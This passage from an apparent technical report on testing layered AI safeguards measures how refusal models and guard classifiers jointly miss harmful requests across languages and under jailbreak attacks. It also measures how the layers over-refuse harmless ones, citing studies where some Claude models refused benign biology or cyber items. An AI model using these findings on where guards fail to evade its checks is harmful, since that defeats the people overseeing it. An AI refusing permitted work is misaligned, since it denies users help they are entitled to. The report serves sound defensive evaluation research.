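| Aegis-Defensive | 66.6% | 35.5% | 90.9% | 79.5% |
| PolyGuard (Qwen2.5) | 72.1% | 35.3% | 93.9% | 86.4% |

Gaps in language coverage can't explain the whole pattern. PolyGuard trained on nine of XSafety's ten languages but only six of MultiJail's ten, yet its score fell much further on XSafety. Llama Guard 3 also did worse on XSafety, although the eight languages *PL-Guard* (2025) lists for Llama Guard include five from XSafety and three from MultiJail. Since all five guards lost more than 30 points on XSafety, the test or its labels may be partly responsible.

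Averages over several languages can also hide a near-total failure in one. Mustafa and Wu report results from RabakBench, a benchmark for Singapore, where WildGuard's F1 score was 78.9% in Singlish, a local creole, and 2.3% in Tamil. Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails scored 66.5% in Singlish and 0.06% in Chinese. Scores near zero mean a guard caught almost none of the harmful items. Chinese has abundant text online, so guards can fail even in widely used languages.

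*UbuntuGuard* (2026), a benchmark for African languages, found that every family of guards scored highest in English. But systems don't always score lower in languages with less data. In a hate-speech competition that Mustafa and Wu describe, the best system scored 0.85 in Bodo, a low-resource language of India, and 0.81 in English. Annotators had agreed more often on the Bodo labels, so careful labelling may have helped.

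#### Refusals

In 2023, chatbots gave unsafe responses to about 83% of MultiJail's jailbreak attempts in Swahili. Onuoha and colleagues cite a 2026 replication in which newer models had largely closed the gap between languages for single requests. Longer conversations in low-resource languages still produced harmful responses 42–71% of the time, depending on the model and language.

For *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026), Zhang, Patel and colleagues ran MultiJail's 315 prompts in ten languages on 61 configurations, each a model with particular sampling settings. They collected ten responses per prompt, or about 1.9 million in all. The share of unsafe responses ranged from 2.3% to 28.1%.

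GPT models often did worst in Swahili or Javanese, as earlier work would predict. But 22 of the 61 configurations did worst in English, including all 16 from the Grok family. Grok gave unsafe responses to 22.0% of English prompts and 12.3% of Bengali ones. On XSafety, 22 of 53 configurations also did worst in English. The models were older or smaller than today's leading ones, so these results are more useful for deciding what a developer should test than for judging how current products behave.

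#### False refusals

A low miss rate may mean only that a system refuses too much. Mustafa and Wu found that just five of the 27 safety benchmarks systematically measured false refusals or similar errors. One of the five, LinguaSafe, covers 12 languages. On LinguaSafe, Claude gave fewer unsafe answers in Arabic and Thai than in English, but was more likely to treat harmless requests in those languages as dangerous.

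Some filters block text that a language model scores as statistically unusual. In another benchmark, such filters blocked 87.1% of harmless Bengali queries and 97.9% of harmless queries that mixed languages.

### Finding the cause

A high miss rate in one language can have three main causes, which need different remedies.

| Cause | Typical evidence | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Little safety data in the language | The model handles ordinary tasks well but misses harmful requests that it refuses in English | Train on reviewed safety examples in the language and see whether misses fall |
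| Weak general ability | The model also misunderstands harmless requests | Compare scores on ordinary tasks with safety scores |
| Translations or labels that nobody reviewed | Failures concentrate on particular items across several models | Have native speakers correct the items, then rerun the test |

Zhang and colleagues used item response theory, a method from educational testing, to separate problems with a whole language from problems with individual prompts:

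P(safe) = σ(α[(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

Here θ is a model's general safety, and δ adjusts it for the language. β is a prompt's difficulty in English, γ is the difficulty that the language adds to every prompt, and τ is the extra difficulty of this prompt in this language. α measures how sharply the prompt distinguishes safer models from less safe ones, and σ converts the result into a probability.

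Suppose α is 1, θ is 2, and δ and β are 0. The model responds safely in English 88% of the time. If the language adds a difficulty of 0.5, the figure falls to 82%. If this prompt adds another 1.5 (τ), it falls to 50%. A high τ is therefore a reason to inspect the prompt before attributing the drop to the language as a whole.

Native speakers rated 945 translated prompts in Chinese, Thai and Bengali for the study and found noticeable or serious problems in 11%. One translation changed "hot-wire a car" to "warm a car". Answering the translated question is harmless, but a grader thinking of the original could count the answer as a safety failure.

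Translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in τ, so mistranslation was a minor cause overall, though it probably accounted for some of the most extreme results. Native speakers examined 30 well-translated prompts with extreme values of τ and found a cultural or conceptual mismatch, such as a reference to the FBI, in 12 of them.

The formula can't show whether a language-wide weakness comes from too little safety data or from weak general ability, but training experiments can help. *The Language Barrier* (2024) trained a model on translated copies of Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset. Training in high-resource languages reduced harmful responses, while training in low-resource languages had little or no effect. This suggests that weak general ability limited what the model could learn, but worse translations could have had the same effect. The experiment is old and should be repeated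 with current models and reviewed data.

A model can also look safer because it is weak in a language, since a confused answer contains no useful instructions. *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (2026) warns that safety tests often fail to distinguish poor behaviour from basic grammatical failure. Zhang and colleagues checked Grok's responses for incomprehension and judged that only 2.2% showed it, so Grok's better results outside English were mostly real refusals.

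### Building and running the test

1. **Choose languages by use and risk.** Start with the languages that people use most, then add smaller ones where a miss could do unusual harm, such as a language spoken in a region with ethnic violence. If users mix languages, the test should too.
2. **Translate a common core of prompts.** Native speakers should check the meaning and the safety label separately. *MrGuard* (2025) used a three-point scale: the label is lost, the label survives but the meaning changes, or both survive.
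3. **Write native items beside the translated ones.** Local writers can draw on laws, incidents, idioms and slang. They should also write harmless prompts that resemble the harmful ones.
4. **Have several native speakers label every item.** They should not see the English label, and their backgrounds should vary for the reasons given in the section on labelling guidelines. Agreement needs reporting for each language, which Onuoha and colleagues found for only 6 of the 25 language portions they audited.
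5. **Run every layer on the same items.** Report misses, false refusals and joint misses for each language, with separate results for translated and native items. Repeat each prompt several times, because Zhang and colleagues found more variable responses in low-resource languages.

The judge needs checking in each language as well, as GPT-4o's poor results in the Arabic test described earlier show.

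Two recent benchmarks can help writers choose topics. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) has 25 harm subcategories for each country, drawn from that country's institutions, platforms and laws. *BabelSafe* (2026) covers 13 language settings and derives its rules from 17 regional regulatory sources. Its 31,000 training examples and 20,000 test examples follow the same rules, so both sets share any omissions in those rules.

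### A 97% average that hides a 70% result

Suppose a developer tests 10,000 harmful requests, with each language's share matching its share of traffic, and 5% are in Swahili. The figures are invented. The last column comes from a separate set of harmless requests with the same mix of languages.

| Language | Harmful requests | Model misses | Guard misses | Both miss | Stopped by at least one layer | Harmless requests refused or blocked |
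|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 7,000 | 560 | 630 | 70 | 99.0% | 3.0% |
| Spanish | 2,500 | 250 | 275 | 80 | 96.8% | 4.0% |
| Swahili | 500 | 200 | 225 | 150 | 70.0% | 12.0% |
| **All** | **10,000** | **1,010** | **1,130** | **300** | **97.0%** | **3.7%** |

Thirty percent of harmful Swahili requests get past both layers, although the overall figure looks reassuring. Swahili makes up 5% of the requests but half of the harmful ones that both layers miss. The layers also block harmless requests from Swahili speakers four times as often as those from English speakers, and making both layers stricter would probably worsen this.

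The model misses 40% of the Swahili requests and the guard misses 45%. If those errors were independent, about 90 requests would get past both. The actual number is 150, which suggests that the layers share a weakness or that some requests are hard for any system.

The developer could easily have missed this with a smaller test. A proportional sample of 1,000 harmful requests would include only 50 in Swahili, giving a margin of error of about 13 percentage points around the 70% figure. With 500 Swahili requests, the margin is about four points. It is therefore better to test a similar number of prompts in each language, then weight the results by traffic if anyone needs an overall figure.

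### Translation or native collection

Translating prompts is much cheaper than paying people to adapt them to their own culture. *All Languages Matter* (2023), the XSafety paper, describes translating 2,800 prompts into nine languages and paying $3,000 for two rounds of professional proofreading, or about 12 cents per translation. Mustafa and Wu report that people earned $19 to $54 an hour adapting prompts for RTP-LX, a toxicity benchmark. If a writer at those rates produced ten prompts an hour, each would cost $1.90 to $5.40, at least 16 times as much as a translation.

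Translated tests also make languages easier to compare, because the requests are meant to be the same in each one. If native speakers write separate prompts for each language, a low score in one language may only mean that its prompts were harder.

Quality checks often miss the errors that remain after translation. XSafety's creators reported a pass rate above 99% in an inspection of 10% of the translations, according to *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (2026). They also acknowledged that the translated sentences might not represent harm in other cultures.

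Quality can also differ between languages that go through the same process. Onuoha and colleagues point out that *UbuntuGuard* used one native reviewer and 20 sampled pairs for each language. Its Swahili policy documents scored 93.3 for translation quality, while the Hausa ones scored 66.4 and were released despite the project's own threshold of 70.

More careful translation helps. Mustafa and Wu report that LinguaSafe cut translation errors from 71% to 12% in Bengali and from 36% to 3% in Malay by combining machine translation, adaptation by language models and human editing. The process still started from English material and used Western harm categories.

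Native collections have their own problems. About two thirds of the contributors to AraSafe, an Arabic collection, came from Egypt. AfriHate covers 15 African languages but has fewer than 200 examples of hate speech in some of those languages. In a third collection, annotators of Kenyan posts barely agreed on how to grade harmful speech (κ = 0.13), so native labels can be unreliable too.

A developer with a limited budget should translate and review a small core set for comparison, then spend most of the remaining money on native items for harms that people express differently in each language. Onuoha and colleagues would start with self-harm and sexual content in Hausa and Swahili, because speakers often refer to these topics indirectly and neither language has native data for them.

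## Measuring whether layers miss the same cases

In the previous section's invented test, the model and the guard both missed 150 Swahili requests, compared with about 90 expected if their errors were independent. The error correlation, φ, puts such excesses on a common scale. It is 0.49 for Swahili, 0.22 for Spanish and 0.04 for English. Pooling the three languages gives 0.19, which would hide how little the guard adds in Swahili.

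### Running the test

Measuring overlap takes more planning than testing one layer, because every layer has to see the same items.

1. **Collect harmful items that no layer trained on.** They should include the topics and languages that earlier checks identified as weak. If each layer misses about 10%, a test of 1,000 items will contain only about 10 joint misses by chance, so a much smaller test is of little use.
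2. **Run each layer alone.** The developer tests the model with the guard switched off, then gives the guard the same prompts. A guard that reads responses needs a harmful response to every prompt, including those the model refuses. A model with few safeguards can write these, as in Aegis2.0.
3. **Score the results with labels of separate origin.** The people and models that supply these labels should not appear in the lineage register for any of the layers.
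4. **Keep one row per item.** Each row records which layers missed the item, along with its topic and language.
5. **Repeat the runs.** A model may refuse a request once and answer it the next time. The repeats show how much of the result is chance.
6. **Run the layers together.** Layers can affect one another in ways that separate tests don't reveal.

The third step matters most when the layers share a labelling flaw. In the first section's example, where both layers passed the same 50 stalking requests, φ is about 0.49 with correct labels but 0 with the developer's own labels, because those requests are then left out of the calculation.

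### Calculating φ

Suppose a model and a guard each miss 100 of 1,000 harmful requests, and 46 of those requests are the same.

| | Guard misses | Guard catches | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Model misses** | 46 | 54 | 100 |
| **Model catches** | 54 | 846 | 900 |
| **Total** | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

If p₁ and p₂ are the two miss rates, then:

joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + φ√(p₁(1−p₁)p₂(1−p₂))

The first term is the joint miss rate if the two layers' errors were independent, here 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, or 10 requests. The square root is 0.09, so φ = (0.046 − 0.01) / 0.09 = 0.40. The formula is exact for any two layers tested on the same items, whatever causes their errors to overlap.

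The conditional miss rate, which is the share of one layer's misses that the other layer also misses, is often easier to use when deciding whether to add a layer. Here it is 46%, but it would be 10% if the two layers' misses were independent. The guard therefore stops 54 of the 100 requests that the model lets through, rather than the 90 the developer would expect from the guard's own miss rate.

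If two layers have different miss rates, the conditional miss rate depends on which layer comes first. Suppose the model misses 50 requests and the guard misses 200, including all 50 of the model's. Adding the guard to the model catches no more requests, since the guard misses 100% of what the model misses. Adding the model to the guard removes 150 of the guard's 200 misses.

In this second example φ is only 0.46, even though the overlap is as large as it can be. Two layers can reach a φ of 1 only if their miss rates are equal. Otherwise, if p₁ is the lower rate, the maximum is:

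φₘₐₓ = √(p₁(1−p₂) / (p₂(1−p₁)))

A φ of 0.46 would mean moderate overlap between two layers that each miss 10% of items. If one layer misses 5% and the other 20%, the same φ would mean that the second misses every item the first misses. Developers should therefore report φ as a share of its maximum when the miss rates are far apart. Two layers that each miss 10% and never miss the same item have a φ of −0.11, the minimum for those miss rates.

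Sampling error is considerable even with 1,000 items. The 95% interval for the φ of 0.40 runs from about 0.31 to 0.49, and with 100 items it would be about three times as wide.

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested safeguards that check an AI agent's actions before they run. Two model judges each missed 10.5% of the actions they should have blocked. Both judges missed 5.2% of these actions, compared with the 1.1% expected if their errors were independent.

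### Allowing for difficulty

Some requests are hard for any layer, and this alone makes errors overlap. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 requests are hard, and each layer misses 40% of them and 2.5% of the other 800. Each layer again misses 100 requests.

| Items | Misses per layer | Joint misses that difficulty predicts | Joint misses observed | φ within the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 hard | 80 | 32 | 45 | 0.27 |
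| 800 easy | 20 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.03 |
| **All 1,000** | **100** | **32.5** | **46** | |

The prediction assumes that errors are independent within each group, so the 32 joint misses predicted for the hard items are 200 × 0.4 × 0.4. Difficulty alone predicts 32.5 joint misses in total, more than three times the 10 predicted from the overall miss rates. It accounts for 22.5 of the 36 excess joint misses and leaves 13.5. If errors on the hard items were independent, their joint count would rarely differ from 32 by more than seven, so the remaining excess is probably not due to chance.

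But the remainder is a poor estimate of the effect of shared data, and it can be too high or too low. Two groups measure difficulty only crudely, because some of the 200 hard requests will be harder than others. This variation creates further overlap that is not attributed to difficulty in the table.

The correction can also remove part of the effect it is meant to measure. Suppose 30 of the hard requests concern stalking, and both layers miss all 30 because of one wrong labelling rule. If each layer also misses 50 of the other 170 hard requests, independent errors would produce about 15 joint misses among them, for a total of 45, as in the table. The shared rule would cause 30 of those joint misses, but the table leaves only 13 unexplained because the stalking requests are grouped with the other hard requests.

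A developer can't measure difficulty using the results of the two layers under test, since their joint misses would then count as evidence of difficulty. The share of other guards that miss an item is a reasonable measure if the register shows that those guards had separate data. Otherwise, they may miss the stalking requests for the same reason as the two layers, which would make the requests look hard. Expert ratings avoid this problem, although the items experts find hard may not be the ones models get wrong.

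As in a label audit, reading the items helps too, since 30 stalking requests among 46 joint misses would stand out at once.

### Seven safeguards around two older models

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) report the most detailed measurements of overlap between safeguards in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* They first distinguish three quantities that are easily confused.

| Quantity | What stays the same | What it shows |
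|---|---|---|
| Shared weak points | The harmful request, though each safeguard faces wording adapted to it | Whether an attacker can get the same kinds of help past both safeguards |
| Shared misses | The exact prompt | Whether both safeguards miss one input |
| Failures of the whole stack | Nothing, because the attacker adapts to the complete system | How often the product fails |

The joint miss formula applies to shared misses. Two safeguards can share every weak point and still have few shared misses, because wording that gets past one may fail against the other. Neither the number of shared weak points nor the number of shared misses predicts how often the complete stack fails.

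Alotaibi and Ahmed protected Vicuna-7B, an open model from 2023, with seven safeguards:

- a guard model
- two filters that look for unusual text
- two probes, which are small classifiers that read the model's internal activity
- an instruction that encourages the model to refuse
- a method that queries the model with altered copies of the prompt and takes a vote

They then tested each safeguard against 100 harmful requests under automated attack, and ran the whole test three times. They repeated the study on Llama 2, another 2023 model.

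#### A baseline from repeated runs

Before comparing safeguards, Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked the unprotected model three times and compared the runs. The average correlation between runs (φ) was 0.62. No safeguard was present, so this correlation came from the requests, the model and the attack. The overlap between two safeguards is therefore evidence about that pair only if their φ is above 0.62.

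No pair clearly exceeded the baseline. Among the 15 pairs that didn't include the guard model, φ ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. Five of them were above the baseline, by 0.026 at most, but the three estimates behind the baseline differed by 0.094, and the typical 95% interval for a pair was 0.34 wide. The six pairs that included the guard had values between 0.01 and 0.11. The guard let almost nothing through, so there were hardly any misses to correlate.

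Request difficulty explained much of the overlap. Alotaibi and Ahmed measured difficulty by how often each request succeeded against the unprotected model. Controlling for it lowered the average φ for the 15 pairs from 0.585 to 0.171, a reduction of 71%. By a second statistical method, difficulty accounted for 83% of the overlap. On Llama 2 the reduction was only 34%, so neither figure is a general estimate.

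Alotaibi and Ahmed acknowledge that these results do not show that the safeguards were independent. Their baseline is also hard to exceed. Five of the six other safeguards barely changed the attack's success rate (0.72 to 0.75, against 0.74 without them). Testing two safeguards that do almost nothing is close to testing the unprotected model twice, so their φ should be near the baseline and could hardly be far above it. The study is therefore better evidence about weak safeguards than about a strong model paired with a strong guard.

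The design also allows one small test of shared training data. The two probes learned from the same pool of examples, while the other trained safeguards shared no training data with each other. The probes had the highest φ of any pair, both before allowing for difficulty (0.646) and after (0.268). Shared data would produce this result, but the first figure is within the noise around the baseline, and the probes also read the same model in the same way, which could raise φ too. One probe was better at telling two harmless collections apart than at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones, so it had apparently learned to recognise topics more than harm.

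#### Identical prompts and the whole stack

When every safeguard ran on the same 800 prompts, φ reached 1.00 for one pair. Neither safeguard in that pair blocked any prompts, so both passed on the model's own answers and their results had to match. Two other safeguards blocked only 7 and 30 prompts. Including the unprotected model as a column in the results helps identify inactive safeguards, because their results will match the model's almost perfectly.

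Separate tests also made the combined stack look more effective than it was. When the six safeguards other than the guard model were tested one at a time, all six failed on the same 47% of requests. When they were combined, the stack failed on 57%. The strongest of the six failed on 65% by itself, so stacking reduced failures by 8 percentage points, less than half the 18 points the separate tests implied. With the guard model included, the stack failed on only 2% of requests, too few to compare separate and combined testing.

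The gap was larger for harmless prompts. Alotaibi and Ahmed used 100 prompts matched to the harmful ones and 400 from OR-Bench, a test of excessive refusal.

| False refusal rate | Matched prompts | OR-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Composed: at least one safeguard refuses when tested alone | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Predicted if the safeguards refused independently | 0.81 | 0.97 |
| Measured on the assembled stack | 0.83 | 0.995 |

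The composed rate of 0.60 is below 0.81 because the safeguards refused many of the same prompts. For a given set of refusal rates, this overlap helps users because the safeguards refuse fewer harmless prompts in total. But the full stack also refused 23 matched prompts that no safeguard had refused alone. Some safeguards change the model's instructions or replace its answer with the result of a vote, and together these changes caused new refusals. The comparison was uninformative on Llama 2 because the unprotected model already refused half the matched prompts and the full stack refused all of them.

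The guard itself let through 3% of attempts under one attack method and 19% under another that had about a thirtieth of the computing budget. A φ measured under one kind of attack may therefore not hold under another. Developers should report the type of test along with φ, and should treat φ as uninformative when the layers almost never fail.

### How far language models share errors

Refusal-trained models and most guards are language models, so general research on language models' errors gives some idea of the overlap to expect. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) compared 130 models on two sets of multiple-choice questions. Their measure takes how often two models give the same answer and subtracts the agreement expected from two independent models with the same accuracy. It also accounts for each model's confidence.

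When the verdict is only safe or unsafe, the measure reduces to κ, the agreement statistic from the section on labelling guidelines, applied to whether each layer was right or wrong. In the worked example, the layers were both right or both wrong on 892 of 1,000 requests, and 820 would be expected if their errors were independent. So κ is (0.892 − 0.820) / (1 − 0.820) = 0.40, which equals φ because the two layers have the same miss rate.

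Goel and colleagues found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, even when the models came from different developers. Mistakes were only slightly more similar on harder questions, so difficulty did not seem to explain the trend. They also found that, after accounting for accuracy, model judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own. This is another reason to check a model judge against human judgments.

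Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. On one leaderboard, with 71 models and about 14,000 questions, the models agreed 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. On another, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Agreement was higher between models that shared a company or an architecture, but it was also higher between accurate models that shared neither. Buying a guard from a different company may therefore reduce shared errors without eliminating them.

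This measure doesn't transfer directly to safety layers, because a layer that judges a harmful request can be wrong only by letting it through. Two layers that both miss a request therefore always agree. Kim and colleagues show that models tend to make the same mistakes, but their results can't provide a value of φ for a model and its guard.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) calculated φ for nine models from seven families. The models judged how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one follows from the other, and Kohli scored them against the majority view of 100 people per item. The average φ was 0.39. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, while fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. By the formula used earlier for duplicate prompts, nine models with this much overlap are equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones.

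Difficulty explained little of the overlap in Kohli's study. Kohli grouped the items by how much the 100 people disagreed, then shuffled each model's errors within the groups, which keeps the effect of difficulty and removes any other link between the models. The average φ fell to 0.06. Alotaibi and Ahmed attributed most of the overlap they found to difficulty, but they measured difficulty by a model's own failures and used different tasks, so the two results don't contradict each other. The results suggest that a developer should repeat the difficulty correction with a second measure and report both results.

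Evidence from safety prompts suggests that models in the same family tend to fail on the same prompts. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) tested seven models on 6,000 prompts. Of these, 509 drew a harmful response from at least one model, and 18 drew one from all seven. On 43 prompts, all three of Google's Gemma models failed and the other four models did not. The Gemma models failed on 5.6% of prompts on average, so if their errors were independent, all three would fail together on about one prompt. The overlap could come from the safety data that Google used or from pretraining, the earlier and much larger stage of training on general text.

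#### When the safety data stays the same

Chang, Kuo and colleagues come closest to separating those two explanations in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026). They started with 75 small base models that had only been pretrained, with three separate training runs on each of 25 collections of data. They gave each base model the same safety training twice, changing only the order of the examples, then measured how often each of the 150 resulting models failed to refuse each of about 3,200 jailbreak prompts.

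| What two models share | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Safety data, pretraining data and the pretraining run itself | 0.984 |
| Safety data and pretraining data | 0.811 |
| Safety data only | 0.779 |

These correlations compare refusal rates over 20 attempts per prompt, corrected for sampling noise, so they are not comparable with a φ based on single attempts. Repeating pretraining on the same data with a different random starting point changed which prompts a model failed on far more than repeating the safety training did. Changing the pretraining data as well made little further difference to which prompts failed, but the data accounted for about half of the variation in how often models failed overall.

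The result in the last row may reflect shared safety data, which is all those models have in common, but it may also reflect the prompts, some of which are difficult for any model. The table does not separate these effects because it has no row for models with different safety data. Chang and colleagues retrained three of the base models on other public safety data, and the advantage of sharing a pretraining run barely changed (0.178, compared with 0.175), so it does not depend on one safety dataset. But they compared models with the same safety data, so the result does not show how much the data itself contributes. The models had only about a billion parameters, and none was a guard.

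### An experiment that would isolate shared data

None of these studies isolates the effect of shared safety data. Alotaibi and Ahmed varied the type of safeguard, Goel and Kim and their colleagues compared finished models that differed in many ways, and Chang and colleagues mainly varied pretraining. *Picking on the Same Person* varied shared training data, but not in safety layers.

The missing experiment needs two safety datasets, A and B, with separate prompts, annotators and guidelines. They should be the same size and contain the same proportion of harmful items. Researchers would train one refusal model and one guard on each dataset, all from the same base model, then test all four refusal-guard pairs on the same harmful items. A third team would write and label those items. In the invented counts below, each layer misses 100 of 1,000 requests.

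| Joint misses | Guard trained on A | Guard trained on B |
|---|---|---|
| **Model trained on A** | 46 | 34 |
| **Model trained on B** | 33 | 45 |

Pairs with shared data average 45.5 joint misses per 1,000 requests, compared with 33.5 for pairs with separate data. Sharing therefore adds 12 joint misses per 1,000 requests, or 0.13 to φ. Every pair has the same base model and is tested on the same items, so overlap from either source should affect all four counts about equally and largely cancel out in the comparison. Each model and guard also appears once with shared data and once with separate data, so one unusually good or bad layer can't account for the result.

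In practice the four layers will not have identical miss rates. Researchers can bring the rates closer by adjusting the guards' thresholds, and account for any remaining difference by reporting φ as a share of the maximum those rates allow. With 1,000 items, the margin of error on the 0.13 would be about 0.09 if the four estimates were independent, so several thousand items would be safer. Researchers should also repeat the training with different random seeds and on several base models, because Chang and colleagues' results depended heavily on the pretraining run.

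Guards that share a base model but not a dataset already exist. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) describes three versions of one guard, all built on Llama 3.1 8B, with one trained on Aegis2.0, one on WildGuardMix and one on ToxicChat. Each version was trained with three random seeds. Comparing the versions' verdicts item by item would be an easy first step. Aegis2.0 and WildGuardMix both draw on the same earlier dataset, so ToxicChat makes a better contrast with either. The full experiment would also need refusal models trained on the same sets.

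If the experiment found an effect, it would not show whether the prompts, the labels or the guidelines caused it. Two further versions of dataset B could help narrow down the cause. One would keep A's prompts but have a new team label them under new guidelines. The other would use new prompts but keep A's annotators and guidelines. If joint misses fell only with the second version, the prompts would be the likelier cause, and buying new labels for old prompts would do little to reduce joint misses.

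A developer can run a smaller version by planting a flaw. It would copy a dataset, mislabel every request on one topic in the copy, and train a model and a guard on each version. If the flaw spreads as expected, joint misses on that topic should rise sharply only when both layers trained on the flawed copy. Because the developer knows what the flaw is, it can also test its own methods, including whether its difficulty correction wrongly removes the flaw's effect from the results. The flawed models would have to stay in the laboratory. The experiment would show how strongly one known flaw affects both layers, but not how many such flaws the real dataset contains.

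## Finding harmless requests that several layers refuse

A flaw in shared data can also make several layers refuse a harmless request. Suppose the labelling guidelines class every prompt about an overdose as harmful. A father asks how much paracetamol is dangerous for a toddler, and annotators mark the prompt "unsafe". The model learns from that label during refusal training to decline such questions, and the guard learns from the same label to block them.

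A model can learn to refuse harmless requests even if every training label is correct. If the word "kill" appears almost only in harmful training prompts, the model can learn to react to the word itself. In *XSTest*, Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) call this lexical overfitting. They suspected it in Meta's Llama 2, which refused to say where to buy a can of coke, but couldn't confirm it because Meta had not disclosed the training data. Group names can have the same effect, as they did in models that Chehbouni and colleagues trained on Anthropic's data.

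A test that uses the same labels counts these refusals as successes. Suppose the test has 970 prompts labelled harmless and 500 labelled harmful, but 30 of the 500 are harmless questions about overdoses. The guard refuses all 30, along with 20 of the 970, and misses 47 of the 470 truly harmful prompts. The developer then corrects the guard so that it passes the 30.

| | Test's labels: before | Test's labels: after | Correct labels: before | Correct labels: after |
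|---|---|---|---|---|
| False refusals | 2.1% | 2.1% | 5.0% | 2.0% |
| Misses | 9.4% | 15.4% | 10.0% | 10.0% |

The correction removes more than half of the false refusals and causes no new misses. But the test shows no benefit and a much higher miss rate, so the developer would probably undo it.

### Adding up refusals across layers

A harmless request gets an answer only if every layer lets it through. The total false refusal rate for two layers is therefore the union of their refusals:

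F = f₁ + f₂ − f₁₂

Here f₁ and f₂ are the layers' separate rates, and f₁₂ is the share of harmless requests that both refuse. The table applies this to 1,000 harmless requests and two layers that each refuse 5%.

| Overlap | Both refuse | Total refused | Answered again if one layer is removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent (φ = 0) | 2.5 | 97.5 | 47.5 |
| Partial (φ = 0.4) | 21.5 | 78.5 | 28.5 |
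| Full (φ = 1) | 50 | 50 | 0 |

Full overlap nearly halves the total, the best result by that measure, but if the refusals come from a shared rule about overdoses, they fall repeatedly on the same people, such as nurses and worried parents. Rewording the question won't help them if they keep the word that triggers both layers.

Full overlap also makes the cause harder to find. If the developer switches off the guard, the model still refuses all 50 requests, so the guard doesn't seem to be a cause. If the developer instead replaces the model with one that answers them, the guard still blocks all 50. The developer has to correct both layers to restore any answers.

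With more layers, independent refusals add up quickly. Five layers that each refuse 5% of harmless requests would together refuse 22.6% of them. Alotaibi and Ahmed's full stack, described in the previous section, refused 83% of one set of harmless requests.

### XSTest and OR-Bench

XSTest has ten types of safe prompt, with 25 handwritten questions of each type. Some use a dangerous word in a harmless sense, such as "kill" for stopping a Python process (a running program). Others ask for a definition, involve violence in a video game, or request a fictional character's private details. Röttger and colleagues also created 200 unsafe prompts by making small edits to the safe ones, such as replacing the Python process with a person. Testers can use the unsafe prompts to identify a model that does well on the safe ones by answering everything.

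In 2023, Llama 2 with its original system prompt fully refused 38% of the 250 safe prompts and partly refused another 21.6%. Without it, the figures were 14% and 15.6%. GPT-4 fully refused only 16 of the prompts, and 13 of those were about fictional characters' private details.

Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *OR-Bench*, set out to build a larger and harder test, which they did in three steps:

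1. Mixtral 8x7B, an open model with few safety restrictions, wrote 2,000 harmful prompts in each of ten categories.
2. After removing duplicates, the researchers had Mixtral rewrite each one as five prompts that should be harmless but look suspicious.
3. GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro voted on whether each new prompt was safe. If they rejected one, another model answered it, and the prompt could still qualify if the judges considered the answer safe.

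The dataset from Cui and colleagues has 80,000 prompts, including a hard set of about 1,000 that at least three of the largest or newest models refused. Developers can use the hard set as a collection of shared refusals, but some of those refusals may be correct. In a check against expert labels, the judges passed 16% of harmful prompts as harmless. Cui and colleagues estimate that up to 1.8% of the prompts that pass are harmful, which would be about 1,400 of the 80,000, more than the hard set contains. Since models tend to refuse harmful prompts, selecting prompts by refusal could concentrate the mislabeled ones in the hard set. A developer should relabel a sample of the hard set before treating every refusal as an error.

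The choice of judges also affects which requests count as harmless. Cui and colleagues tried Claude 3 Opus as a judge but rejected it as too conservative. Claude models then had the most false refusals on the finished benchmark, and some of those refusals may reflect a different standard for what is harmless.

XSTest no longer separates leading models well. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that recent models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google refused 0.4% to 2.8% of XSTest's 250 safe prompts, or between one and seven prompts. Refusals are still common on OR-Bench's hard set, where a classifier blocked Claude Opus 5 from answering 17.4% of the prompts and the model itself refused another 6.2%.

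The paper attributes 73.7% of these refusals to the classifier. Removing the classifier might restore fewer answers than that, because the model might also have refused some or all of the prompts the classifier blocked. Removal could restore answers to anywhere from 0% to 17.4% of the prompts.

A developer who trains on either benchmark can no longer use it as a test, and even WildGuardMix contains prompts inspired by XSTest's categories. OR-Bench's hard set is part of its 80,000 prompts, so training on the full collection includes the test. Removing the hard prompts first isn't enough, because other versions of the same seeds would remain. Even without such training, a good XSTest score is limited evidence. Röttger and colleagues warn that the test can reveal weaknesses but that passing it doesn't establish a general strength, particularly since every prompt is a short English question.

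### Refusals specific to one developer

Many developers' models may refuse a harmless request simply because it looks dangerous. If only one developer's models refuse it, the cause is more likely to be that developer's own data or rules.

Biology and medicine provide several examples. In *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026), refusals lowered Claude Fable 5's scores on exam questions. It failed 258 questions on one medical test, and all three comparison models, including two older Claude models, answered 215 of those correctly. *RefusalBench* (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.7 refused 91.7% of attempts at benign biology prompts, though there were only 12 such prompts. Three models from other developers refused less than 1% of the full set, which also included riskier prompts.

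The pattern can change with the model and the task. According to *BenchBench-Protocol* (2026), the newer Claude Opus 5 refused none of 1,490 requests about laboratory procedures, while Gemini 3.6 Flash refused 106.

Sometimes the refusal message identifies the rule behind the refusal. In *GlobeBench* (2026), which tests how well models simulate environments in text, four Claude models refused between 41% and 80% of the items. They accounted for all 3,696 refusals in the study, and 99.4% of the messages cited the same restriction on cyber content. A reviewer can start by examining that restriction, although these figures don't show how many of the items were harmless.

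### Safety-Flag: one set of items for ten systems

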